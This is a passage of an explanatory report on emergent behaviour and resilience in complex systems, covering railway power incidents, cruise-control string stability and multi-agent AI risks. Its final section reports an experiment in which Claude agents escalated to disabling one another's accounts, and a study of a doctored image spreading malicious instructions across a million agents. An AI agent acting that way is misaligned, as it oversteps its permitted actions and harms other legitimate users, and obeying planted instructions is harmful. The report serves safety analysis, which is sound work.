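# Emergent behaviour and resilience to disturbance as safety concerns in complex AI-enabled systems

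## What emergent behaviour and resilience mean in safety engineering

Safety engineering aims to keep technical systems from injuring people. Much of the work is looking for parts that might break, but engineers have also become more concerned with emergent behaviour and resilience. Emergent behaviour arises from interactions between a system's parts, and nobody would predict it by studying the parts one by one. Resilience is a system's ability to absorb disturbances, stay safe and recover, even when its designers did not foresee the disturbances.

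A railway disruption south of London on 18 December 2019 involved both emergent behaviour and resilience. The voltage feeding the signals rose and stayed high for 20 seconds. Signalling equipment can tolerate brief fluctuations, but this one was unusually long, and four control systems locked themselves out to avoid damage. Every signal around East Croydon, Selhurst, Norwood Junction and Streatham turned red. The railway had three power supplies, but it could switch between them only when power was lost, not when the voltage was too high. Trains stopped for an hour in the evening peak, and the disruption lasted until morning. Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg (2020) concluded in *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems*, a University of Bristol report for the UK's National Infrastructure Commission, that no component had failed or departed from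 its design. In a joint letter to the regulator, the train operator Govia Thameslink Railway (2020) and the track owner Network Rail traced the voltage spike to the way the electricity supplier had configured its equipment at Croydon, and reported that the railway's protection systems "operated as designed".

Trains are safe at red signals, but the stations were dangerous that evening, and staff at Victoria closed the ticket gates to keep crowds off the platforms. An overcrowded platform is a hazard, meaning a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its surroundings. The framework in *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) defines risk as the combination of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. This leaves society to decide what is acceptable. Civil aviation, for instance, tolerates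 a catastrophic event no more than once in a billion flying hours.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection function working correctly. The lockout at Croydon was such a function, and it worked correctly. To persuade a regulator, a system's makers may write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An AI-enabled system has at least one component that uses machine learning or another AI technique, and the system includes its other hardware, its software and its human operators. The definition includes the operators because many of the important interactions involve them.

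### Complex systems and systems with many parts

*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a report on the safety of automated driving, defines a complex system as one whose behaviours emerge from the interactions between its parts and cannot be predicted from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), states explicitly that complexity depends not on the number of parts but on the nature of the interactions and of the system's relationships with other systems and its environment.

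In a city with ten thousand street lamps, each on its own fuse, one lamp's failure doesn't affect the others. An engineer can therefore estimate how many will be dark on a given night by studying one lamp and multiplying. Carhart and colleagues trace this approach to two conditions set out by the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy. The interactions between parts must be absent or weak enough to neglect, and the relations describing the parts must be linear, so that their effects add up. When both conditions hold, engineers can study the parts separately and combine the results. Otherwise, the combined result will be wrong, even for a system with few parts.

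McDermid and colleagues give Conway's Game of Life as an example of a small complex system. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and a short rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and its number of living neighbours. Some patterns move across the grid, although the rule contains nothing about movement. The researchers think small machine learning systems are likely to be complex too, especially if they keep learning in operation.

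Where a system ends is partly the analyst's choice. An analyst assessing how well an automated car drives might include only its sensors, computers and actuators, but one assessing a ride service also has to include other traffic and the city's infrastructure. At Croydon, the supplier's configuration lay outside the railway's own equipment, so an analysis limited to that equipment would have missed it.

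### How far emergence depends on the observer

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby held that complete knowledge of the parts allows complete prediction of the whole, so no extra property can emerge. On his account, properties seem emergent only because the analyst's knowledge is incomplete, and fewer will seem so as instruments and computers improve.

The Croydon event somewhat supports his view. Anyone who had compared the lockout threshold with the trigger setting of the backup supply could have predicted what happened that evening, and Carhart and colleagues doubt that the event counts as more than very weak emergence. It probably also falls outside Burton and McDermid's strict definition, since knowing the interactions would have been enough to predict it. But it fits the looser sense given at the start, in which studying the parts one by one would not reveal the behaviour. The looser sense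 is the useful one for engineers, because so many of their procedures examine one part at a time.

Some scholars propose novelty as the mark of emergence because they dislike definitions that make a scientific phenomenon depend on somebody's ignorance. Novelty raises a similar difficulty, since a behaviour is no longer novel once it has happened. When London's Millennium Bridge opened, its movement led pedestrians to fall into step and shift their weight from side to side for balance, which made the movement worse. Carhart and colleagues fairly describe the initial movement as "unexpected to some", and most surprises in engineering are likewise unexpected only to some people.

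The weak point in Ashby's argument is the phrase "if knowledge is complete". The philosopher David Chalmers separates strong emergence, which nobody could predict even in principle, from weak emergence, which is merely unexpected given how the parts behave. He accepts consciousness as the only clear case of strong emergence, so engineers do not need to consider it. Mark Bedau, another philosopher, argues that one can observe and simulate weak emergence but cannot deduce it by taking the system apart. In the Game of Life, for example, every rule is known and nothing is random, yet there is no general way to find out what a starting pattern will do after a thousand steps except to run them all. Nobody can run every starting state of a system that includes traffic, weather and people, so some interactions stay unpredictable in practice even when every rule is known.

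The systems engineer Mark Maier grades emergence by how well simulation can reproduce it, which is closer to what a test engineer needs to know. In simple emergence, the global behaviour follows easily from the components. In weak emergence, simulations reproduce the behaviour, but engineers cannot reliably predict it in advance. In strong emergence, even full simulations reproduce it inconsistently, and in what Maier calls spooky emergence, it contradicts everything known about the components. Maier's "strong" emergence is therefore much weaker than Chalmers's. Carhart and colleagues conclude from this that, past some point, money may be better spent on the system's ability to cope with unpredicted events than on more elaborate predictive models.

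### Systemic failure

Burton and McDermid use the term systemic failure for a failure of the whole system that comes from interactions between its components' behaviours, or from the system's interactions with its environment or dependence on it. McDermid and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two aircraft examples. If a badly made part seizes a brake and a tyre bursts on landing, the failure is not systemic, because the bad part accounts for it. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents were systemic, in their view, because the unsafe behaviour emerged from the aircraft and its pilots together. Knowledge of the parts and their individual failures might not have revealed that behaviour, though they think a simulation with pilots responding to failures could have. A broken part can still trigger a systemic failure, but it doesn't explain the outcome by itself.

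Systemic failures can also be non-technical. Burton and McDermid describe a human driver and an automated driving system that make conflicting decisions because each has a different picture of the road. They also apply the term to managers and regulators, whose decisions to allow a system onto the road can be inadequate.

For single functions, engineers have a short checklist of ways to fail: the function is missing when needed, present when unwanted, or wrong. McDermid and colleagues knew of no equivalent for systemic failures. A list by the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul, which Carhart and colleagues adopt, comes fairly close:

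- thrashing, in which parts compete for a scarce resource and it keeps switching between them;
- unwanted synchronisation, in which parts that normally act independently start to act together;
- unwanted oscillation, in which feedback drives the system back and forth between states;
- deadlock, in which parts wait on one another in a circle;
- livelock, in which parts keep adjusting to one another and never settle.

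Carhart and colleagues place Croydon "somewhere between deadlock and livelock", which suggests that the labels fit real events only loosely. The Safety Critical Systems Club's Safer Complex Systems Working Group says on its page that current practice does not sufficiently assess and manage complex interactions and emergent behaviours. The group issued version 2.0 of its guidance in 2026 and was discussing a draft of version 2.3 that June.

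### Robustness and resilience

Burton and McDermid define robustness as a system's ability to cope with foreseen events, and resilience as its ability to absorb "the unforeseeable or, at least, unforeseen". The equipment at Croydon could handle two foreseen events, excessive voltage and loss of power, but not a supply that was present and unusable. Technicians still reset the system within an hour, partly because the lockout had protected the equipment, and Carhart and colleagues count the lockout as an act of resilience for that reason. They add that a control centre might have reset the signals remotely if the communication systems had kept their power.

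*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aviation, rail and car industries, instead treats resilience as a synonym for fault tolerance, meaning that the system continues to operate after an error or a fault. It acknowledges that specialists in dependable systems usually mean something wider, that people can justifiably trust the service despite changes, including conditions outside the design envelope.

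The white paper describes nested zones. In the innermost zone, the learned component works normally. In the next, it still handles abnormal or unknown inputs, and this is robustness. Further out, the component fails but other parts of the system prevent an overall failure, and this is resilience. Beyond that, the system fails.

Delseny and colleagues distinguish robustness from resilience by whether the property belongs to a component or to the system around it, while Burton and McDermid distinguish them by whether the designers foresaw the disturbance. Three copies of the same neural network with a majority vote would survive a hardware fault in one copy, which counts as resilience under the white paper's definition, but all three would misread the same unfamiliar scene. This narrower definition also fits Croydon poorly, because no fault had occurred there unless the backup's trigger setting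 is classed as one in hindsight. From here on, this report uses resilience in the wider sense, which includes unforeseen disturbances and recovery from them, and robustness for disturbances that the designers foresaw.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Designers miss things because they are uncertain, and Burton and McDermid distinguish uncertainty about the specification, about the technology and about the assurance argument.

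Specification uncertainty is doubt about what safe behaviour would be in every reasonably foreseeable situation. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a system that has to detect pedestrians. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but then someone has to define "person" in terms that can be applied to a camera image, and each new definition needs another. In a learned component, the training examples fill in what the written definitions leave open, so the dataset becomes part of the specification and can introduce behaviour that nobody asked for. Burton and McDermid use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify. This gap widens as decisions pass from people to machines that lack their understanding of the context.

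Technical uncertainty is a lack of predictability in how the components perform. For example, a camera performs worse in bad weather. Learned components add errors even when they are built without mistakes, because learning is a statistical process, and they may respond differently to similar inputs. These errors pass from sensing to understanding, decision and action. Burton and McDermid warn that they can accumulate along the way and suddenly tip the system into a different mode.

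Assurance uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the evidence in a safety case is valid, whether its reasoning is complete, and whether both will still hold when the system or its surroundings change. Delseny and colleagues illustrate the problem for learned components with a network that fails to recognise one obstacle in a thousand. In a city, with one obstacle a minute, it would fail 0.06 times per hour of driving. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, it would fail 0.001 times per hour. The failure rate differs by a factor of sixty, although the component and its test score are the same. The one-in-a-thousand figure is also only a measurement on a dataset, and in 2021 Delseny and colleagues knew of no practical method for showing how close such a figure is to the error rate in operation.

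Burton and McDermid use the term "ontological uncertainty" for cases where the model contains no knowledge of some relevant aspect of the system, and nothing in the system or its assurance process detects the gap. Only measures from outside can resolve it. This is the main reason they consider robustness insufficient. They also criticise ISO 21448, the road vehicle standard on hazards that arise without any component fault, for not addressing resilience to unknown conditions.

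### How disturbances and interactions feed each other

When the parts of a system react to one another, they can amplify a disturbance. For example, when the first car in a line brakes lightly, cars further back may have to brake hard to a stop. A reaction meant to protect the system can also start a new chain of events.

On 9 August 2019 lightning struck a British transmission line and two electricity generating sites tripped in quick succession. The Office of Rail and Road's *Railway power disruption report* (2020) records that the frequency of the railway's supply fell from 50.0 to 48.8 hertz after 16 seconds, and that trains lost traction power at only one location. The grid's defences then cut off around 1.1 million customers to rebalance supply and demand, while another 550 megawatts of small-scale generation dropped out. According to Carhart and colleagues, onboard protection shut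 down 29 trains within 0.2 seconds of the frequency passing below 49 hertz. Drivers could restart seven, but the other 22 had to wait for a technician and trapped two more working trains. The grid returned to 50 hertz in under four minutes, but the rail disruption continued into the next day.

The trains that needed a technician had newer software, which was meant to improve safety. Under the old version, a driver could clear a lockout without knowing its cause and put the train back into an unsafe condition. Carhart and colleagues found two accounts of whether low frequency was meant to cause a permanent lockout. The regulator recorded that the trains had followed their software design, although their collective response "was not an explicit intention". The operator had reported earlier that, according to the manufacturer, no permanent lockout should have happened. This is a clear example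 of the semantic gap, and it arose without machine learning. Cases like this are why some analysts prefer methods such as STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which examines how parts control one another instead of starting from a list of component failures.

Emergent behaviour is often what people want from a system. A warm house, for example, depends on water, gas and electricity networks working together, and none of them could provide it alone. Carhart and colleagues list resilience among the beneficial emergent properties of infrastructure. They also discuss the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's argument that complex systems keep working because their parts, including people, vary what they do to suit the circumstances. These variations occasionally combine to cause an accident, but engineers who remove them to make a system safer may also remove its ability to adapt. Nobody counts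 how often drivers break the speed limit to avoid a collision, so analysts who rely on accident records see that kind of variation only when it goes wrong.

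## How small disturbances grow in a line of automated vehicles

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at the speed its driver has chosen until a slower vehicle appears ahead, then keeps a set distance behind that vehicle. The controller can be a few lines of arithmetic with no learned component. Even so, when every car in a line uses it, a light touch of the brakes at the front can grow into a near stop at the back. This effect is easier to study in a classical controller than in a learned one, because an engineer can write down the whole rule and calculate when a disturbance will grow.

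### The control law for one car

A common rule sets the car's acceleration from two terms:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − τ × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The gap is the distance to the car ahead, minus the few metres left between the cars when both are stopped. The time gap τ (tau) is the controller's target gap, measured in seconds of travel. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) with τ = 1.2 seconds, the target gap is 36 metres. The first term corrects the spacing, the second corrects the difference in speed, and the constants k₁ and k₂ set the strength of each correction.

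Suppose the car ahead slows by 1 m/s and stays at the lower speed. The follower's target gap shrinks by 1.2 metres, so it must settle exactly that much closer to the car ahead. If it brakes too gently at first, it gets closer than that and must then travel slower than the car ahead to reopen the gap. The third car therefore faces a deeper slowdown than the second did. A larger k₂ reduces the effect because the follower matches speed sooner. A larger τ reduces it because the follower can close up further before the gap becomes too short.

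### From one car to the next

Let u be the speed of the car ahead and v the follower's speed, both as departures from a steady cruising speed. The gap changes at the rate u − v, so differentiating the control law once removes the gap from it:

v″ = k₁(u − v − τv′) + k₂(u′ − v′)

The Laplace transform turns each differentiation into multiplication by a variable s, and ordinary algebra can do the rest. The ratio of the follower's speed to the leader's, which engineers call the transfer function, is

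G(s) = (k₂s + k₁) / (s² + (k₂ + k₁τ)s + k₁)

Setting s = iω gives the response to a steady oscillation with angular frequency ω, in radians per second. The size of G at that frequency is the gain, the factor by which a speed oscillation grows or shrinks from one car to the next:

|G(iω)|² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₂ + k₁τ)²ω²)

A line of cars is string stable if the gain does not exceed 1 at any frequency, which means that the numerator must never be larger than the denominator. After multiplying out the brackets, k₁² and k₂²ω² appear on both sides and cancel. Dividing what remains by ω² leaves

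ω² + k₁(k₁τ² + 2k₂τ − 2) ≥ 0

The frequency can be as close to zero as one likes, so this holds at every frequency only if

k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2

When the left side is below 2, slow oscillations grow along the line while quick ones still fade.

The stability of a single car is a separate requirement and much easier to meet. A follower behind a leader at constant speed always settles as long as k₁ and k₂ + k₁τ are both positive, so an engineer who tests one car behind a steady leader will miss string instability. Two cars are enough to reveal it only if the engineer varies the leader's speed and compares the two cars' motion. String instability is emergent only in the looser sense that applies to the Croydon event, because anyone who knows the rule and how the cars interact can predict it.

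### The same controller with different settings

With τ = 1.2 s, k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.3, the left side of the condition is 0.144 + 0.72 = 0.864, which is too small to meet it, so any oscillation with a period longer than about 19 seconds grows. The oscillation that grows most has a period of about 29 seconds, and each car multiplies its size by about 1.13. Over ten cars, an oscillation of 1 m/s becomes one of about 3.5 m/s. Raising k₂ to 0.8 lifts the left side to 2.064 and stops the growth. Doubling the time gap while keeping k₂ at 0.3 also stops it.

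| Time gap τ | k₂ | k₁τ² + 2k₂τ | Gain per car at a 29-second period | 1 m/s oscillation after ten cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 0.3 | 0.864 | 1.13 | 3.5 m/s |
| 1.2 s | 0.8 | 2.064 | 0.97 | 0.7 m/s |
| 2.4 s | 0.3 | 2.016 | 0.93 | 0.5 m/s |

Each car is stable on its own in all three rows.

### Limits of the linear model

The calculation assumes that the car measures everything instantly, but real sensors and their filters take time. If the measurements of the gap and of the leader's speed arrive d seconds late, the same algebra for very slow oscillations raises the right side of the condition from 2 to 2 + 2d(k₂ + k₁τ). The second row of the table meets the original condition by only 0.064, and a delay of 0.035 seconds is enough to eliminate that margin. A car that barely meets the simple condition is therefore probably not string-stable.

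The model is also linear, so doubling the disturbance at the front doubles it everywhere. Brakes and engines have limits, and a car's speed cannot fall below zero, so the formula no longer describes an oscillation large enough to reach those limits. The condition also concerns steady oscillations, and a single brief dip can deepen slightly even in a line that satisfies it.

Real cars also differ from one another and change lanes. In a mixed line, the gains of successive cars multiply, so one car that damps strongly can offset several that amplify. Lane changes are harder to include in this analysis because a car that cuts in changes the gap instantly.

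### Cruise control systems on sale in 2018

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They could not read the manufacturers' software, so they drove each car behind a lead car whose speed varied on a schedule. They then fitted the control law above, with a sensor delay, to the recorded speeds. All seven cars were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings.

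None of them came close to passing. Even without the delay, string stability requires the left side to be at least 2, and the fitted constants give values between 0.30 and 0.89. The fitted delays, from 0.15 to 0.99 seconds, make string stability even harder to achieve.

The researchers then put seven cars of the same model, all set to the shortest following gap, behind a lead car. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, and by the last car the 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23% per car. The last car fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its cruise control, and the system handed control back to the driver. The fitted model had predicted that this car would slow only to about 33 mph, so it underestimated the instability.

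An unstable line amplifies only some disturbances. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, had earlier tested a 2015 electric car and found it string unstable, yet in lines of moderate length it damped some disturbances. This is consistent with the formula, in which only oscillations below a certain frequency grow. A demonstration with a few cars and one sharp tap on the brakes might therefore look reassuring even if the line is unstable.

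Human drivers cause waves too, and the seven-model study did not compare human driving with commercial cruise control. Gunter and colleagues caution that cruise control could still limit the growth of waves better than people do, in which case introducing it would be a net benefit.

### One automated car in a ring of human drivers

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, used automation to remove waves that human drivers had created. They put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres round, repeating an earlier experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues in which jams formed without any junction, hill or lane change. They told the drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to close any gap that opened. Stop-and-go waves appeared in every run, and the researchers then changed how one car drove.

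In the first run, that car held a chosen speed and slowed only when the gap became too small. The team raised the chosen speed in steps. At 7.5 m/s the car matched the average speed of the traffic and hardly needed to brake. Compared with when the wave was present, the spread of speeds fell by 81%, fuel consumption by 42.5%, and heavy braking from 8.58 to 0.12 events per vehicle per kilometre. Traffic throughput rose by 14.1%. At 8 m/s the car was faster than the traffic around it, kept catching up with the car ahead, and brought the wave back. The wave shrank again when the team returned the car to 7.5 m/s, and reappeared when a human driver took over.

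A trained driver following the same strategy without automation roughly halved the spread of speeds and raised throughput by 9.8%. A second automatic controller, which estimated the right speed for itself, cut the spread by 55% but lowered throughput by 2.5%, so smoother traffic does not always mean higher throughput. Much depends on choosing the right speed, which an observer could supply on the ring because the same cars kept coming round. The headline figures also compare the wave with the best interval of each run. When the first controller returned to 7.5 m/s, the spread was 1.14 m/s, compared with 0.64 m/s the first time.

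### A hundred cars in Tennessee

The CIRCLES project applied the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022, putting 100 automated cars into ordinary traffic. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang et al., 2024) describes a two-layer design. A central planner calculated target speeds for stretches of the road and sent them to the cars over the mobile phone network. Its commercial traffic data were about three minutes old and averaged over roughly half a mile, so it corrected them with reports that the cars sent every second. A controller in each car then combined the target speed with the car's own local measurements.

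On 97 of the cars, this controller was trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions in a simulation and adjusts itself towards those that score well. The score penalised strong acceleration, departures from the planner's target, fuel use and gaps outside set limits. In training, the automated car followed a simulated car that replayed a recording of a real driver on the interstate, and simulated human drivers followed the automated car. The researchers deliberately chose settings for those human drivers that make waves grow. The simulation had only one lane, so it included no interactions with cars in neighbouring lanes.

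The learned controller could only change the speed and gap settings of the factory cruise control, with no direct control of the brakes or accelerator. The gap settings corresponded to about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. The speed setting was limited to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average, and always to between 20 and 73 mph. The factory system remained responsible for avoiding collisions. This kept the learned controller away from the most dangerous decisions, but it also left car-following to commercial cruise control, the kind of system that had failed the string-stability tests.

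*Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025), an overview of automated vehicle research, described the test as the largest of its kind on an open road, as far as anyone knew. It said the team had reported smoother flow, less congestion and lower energy use for all drivers. The project had aimed to improve energy efficiency by at least 10%. According to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), evaluating any improvement relies heavily on the accuracy of the project's energy models.

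Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, measured the effect of a single car in the same test. The team derived its controller from a mathematical model of traffic rather than using a learned one. Roadside cameras tracked the surrounding vehicles during one morning rush hour. The variance of speed over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car was 50% lower than in front of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car. This is good evidence that one car can smooth traffic on a real road, but it comes from one drive, and the comparison is valid only if traffic ahead of the car and behind it would otherwise have been alike.

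The worked example helps explain why the effect faded. Nineteen human drivers who each multiplied a wave by 1.13 would undo a tenfold reduction. Hayat and colleagues expected 30 to 100 human drivers around each automated car. Real drivers may amplify waves less than in the example, but the number of them between automated cars clearly matters.

Small trials could not have shown how the whole fleet would affect traffic. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they might not fully understand the road's behaviour, or their ability to control it, until testing began at a scale large enough to show an effect. They therefore made the controllers interchangeable, so they could use data less than a day old to choose which one to run next.

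### Learned controllers since the Tennessee test

Recent research goes beyond keeping a distance in one lane. Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, simulate automated cars joining a closely spaced group, or platoon, with human drivers nearby. They consider limiting risk either by penalising risky behaviour during training or by adding a separate safety controller that constrains the learned one. The safety controller gives a firmer limit, because a penalty only discourages behaviour that came up in training. But when a safety controller brakes abruptly, it creates a new disturbance for the cars behind.

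*Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) combines car-following with lane changes. A car adjusts its acceleration continuously but changes lane only occasionally, and forcing both onto the same timescale makes training unstable. Human drivers add to the difficulty because some yield and others cut in when offered the same gap.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) examines differences between cars. In its driving task, a learned controller has to damp the oscillations of the traffic ahead while the researchers vary the car's mass, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip. All of these affect how quickly a car can carry out a command, and a slower response has much the same effect as the delay discussed above.

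Researchers also now have far more data on real waves. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday morning traffic from 2024, recorded by 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the same interstate. The researchers sent virtual vehicles through the measured traffic to generate more than 500,000 trajectories. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a deployed system that uses learning to set the road's speed limits rather than to control its cars. Learned speed limits and learned cruise control can therefore act on the same stretch of traffic, and each changes the conditions in which the other operates.

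The condition can't be applied directly to a neural network, which has no k₁ and k₂. An engineer can approximate these constants by slightly varying the network's inputs around one speed and one gap and measuring how the commanded acceleration changes, but the results may not hold at another speed or after retraining. The controller on the 97 CIRCLES cars received only whether there was a car ahead, not the distance to it, so its effect on a line of cars depended on the underlying cruise control.

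### Collisions, lost flow and the cost of short gaps

A growing wave is not necessarily a collision risk. In the first row of the table, the tenth car's speed swings by 3.5 m/s over a period of 29 seconds, which takes less than 0.8 m/s² of acceleration or braking. At 30 m/s, its gap varies between about 29 and 43 metres. The cars are not close to colliding, although the wave wastes fuel and road capacity and might annoy passengers.

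Whether two cars can avoid colliding depends on their speeds, their gap and their brakes. Hayat and colleagues build this into their controller as a maximum safe speed:

safe speed = √(2b(h − s₀ + u²/2B))

Here h is the distance to the car ahead, s₀ a fixed safety margin, u the leader's actual speed, and b and B the hardest braking that the follower and the leader can manage. Below this speed the follower can stop in time even if the leader brakes as hard as possible. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, and the leader can brake at 8 m/s² but the follower only at 6 m/s². The leader needs 56 metres to stop and the follower needs 75, so the follower needs a gap of about 19 metres beyond the safety margin. A time gap of 1.2 seconds provides 36 metres, and the spare 17 metres cover a delay of just under 0.6 seconds before the follower's brakes act.

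Amplification reduces that allowance. If the leader brakes hard when the wave has already shortened the tenth car's gap by 7 metres, the tenth car's allowable delay drops to about a third of a second. The swings are larger further back, and by about the 23rd car the gap closes completely in the linear model, which would also require braking of nearly 4 m/s². The outcome then depends on factors the model leaves out, such as emergency braking. Gunter and colleagues give the same warning about their simulations, in which they counted a negative gap as a collision.

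A wave can also become a safety problem when a driver has to take over or when sensor data is wrong. In the eight-car test, the driver had to take over in the middle of the deepest slowdown. Hayat and colleagues' formula guarantees safety only if the car starts at a safe speed, nobody cuts in dangerously and the measured gap is correct. During their experiment, the front sensor lost its signal several times. Hills, bends or a radar fault can cause such losses, and without further protection the controller could then greatly overestimate the gap and drive too fast.

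Longer gaps help reduce both collisions and waves, but they also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. If a car and its standstill distance occupy 7 metres, a lane at 30 m/s can carry about 2,500 cars an hour with a time gap of 1.2 seconds, and under 1,400 with 2.4 seconds. The real loss may be smaller, since a lane full of waves carries fewer cars than its theoretical capacity. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into long gaps, and each cut-in is a new disturbance.

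In the 2018 cars, the longest gap setting generally slowed the growth of disturbances but did not stop it. In all seven models, the fitted k₂ was lower at the longest setting than at the shortest, so the cars responded less strongly to differences in speed. The weaker response offset part of the benefit of the extra distance, which may help explain why disturbances still grew. However, raising k₂ also magnifies measurement errors. An error of 0.5 m/s in the speed difference produces an unwanted acceleration of 0.15 m/s² when k₂ is 0.3, and 0.4 m/s² when it is 0.8.

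Keeping a fixed distance at every speed does not work with these sensors, because it sets τ to zero, which makes the left side of the condition zero whatever the other constants are. Cars that exchange data by radio can avoid this limit, because a car can begin to respond before the slowdown reaches it. Gunter and colleagues cite experiments in which connected cruise control achieved string stability, though no car on the market offered it in 2019. If the radio link fails, the cars have to rely on their own sensors at gaps too short for those sensors, and they must spread out without setting off a wave of braking.

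## How groups of AI agents behave differently from single agents

An AI agent, as software companies now use the term, is a language model running in a loop. It reads its instructions and a record of earlier steps, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result, and continues until it finishes or its budget runs out. Agents can affect one another through anything they can write, including messages, files, code and changes to a shared database. No formula covers all of these the way the string-stability condition covers gaps and speed differences in a line of cars, so the evidence comes from experiments and one large incident in July 2026.

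### Hammond and colleagues' classification

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort group failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal and still fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, for example in a market. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

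- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something that another does not;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections changes the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops;
- problems of commitment and trust, where agents cannot make credible promises and so miss gains they could share;
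- emergent agency, where harmless agents together acquire goals or capabilities that none has alone;
- multi-agent security, where a group is open to attacks that a single agent is not.

Hammond and colleagues say the factors overlap and the list may be incomplete. They add in a footnote that some group failures come from incompetence or vulnerability, whatever the agents' goals are. That footnote applies to many of the failures a safety engineer deals with, including the one at Croydon, where nothing had conflicting goals. Asking how the harm spreads is often more useful. It can spread through an error that later agents treat as fact, a reaction that provokes another reaction, a norm that nobody specified, or a mistake that every copy of a model makes at once.

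### Errors that later agents treat as fact

If one agent misreads a source and passes on a summary, the next agent sees only the summary, which is written as confidently as everything else, and has no particular reason to doubt it. A third agent may then receive the claim from both and count it as confirmed, although it came from a single misreading.

Hammond and colleagues measured how facts are lost along such a chain. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles and tried to answer the questions after each rewrite. It got about 96% right at the start and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers, which an editor checking only that rewrite might let through. The experiment probably overstates the problem for a well-designed team, because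 the prompts asked for things like a humorous version or one for teenagers, and a humorous version will lose details even when no one makes an error.

Some errors can copy themselves from one agent to another. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues in which one doctored image spread malicious instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of compromised agents doubles every round, it grows from one to a million in 20 rounds, and a network twice as large takes only one more round.

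How far an error spreads also depends on which agents receive each other's work. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested this in teams of agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, either by rewriting an agent's profile to make it permanently faulty or by injecting errors into its output. Averaged over several tasks, accuracy fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent hands its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat teams, where agents deal with one another as equals, and by only 5.5% in hierarchical teams. The paper attributes the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same work and can spot the odd one out.

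The ranking held for both models and both ways of introducing errors, so it is more reliable than the exact percentages, which come from models that are old by 2026 standards. The hierarchy helps only if the top agent is sound and the versions it compares do not all contain the same error.

### Agents that react to one another

An agent that meets an obstacle usually tries another way around it. When two agents do this while editing the same file, each can keep undoing the other's work indefinitely, a failure Mogul lists as livelock. The conflict gets worse if each failed attempt prompts a stronger one.

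*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published in August 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a test of a situation like one the company had seen in real use. Researchers started three instances of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each to translate the same Python program, on a fourth machine, into a different programming language. The agents did not know about one another at first, and the researchers observed them for four hours. According to *When AI agents clash*, a report on the technology news site Techstrong.ai, the agents treated interference from the others as deliberate obstruction and escalated to disabling one another's accounts.

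The agents' instructions were incompatible, so some failure was certain, but the agents caused further damage by acting against each other. Disabling an account that keeps overwriting one's work is a defensible response to an intruder, and might count as a success in a test of a single agent facing one. In this experiment, the supposed intruder was another agent with equally legitimate instructions. Anthropic's researchers warn more generally that harmless individual quirks "might compound into unwanted global outcomes".

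Mutual adaptation does not always make things worse. Wang and Wellman (2020), cited by Hammond and colleagues, studied spoofing, a form of market manipulation. They found that a spoofer could adapt to evade successively better detectors, but the adaptations made its spoofing less effective. With agents, as with cruise control, whether a loop amplifies or damps a disturbance depends on the strength of each response.

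### Conventions and roles that nobody specified

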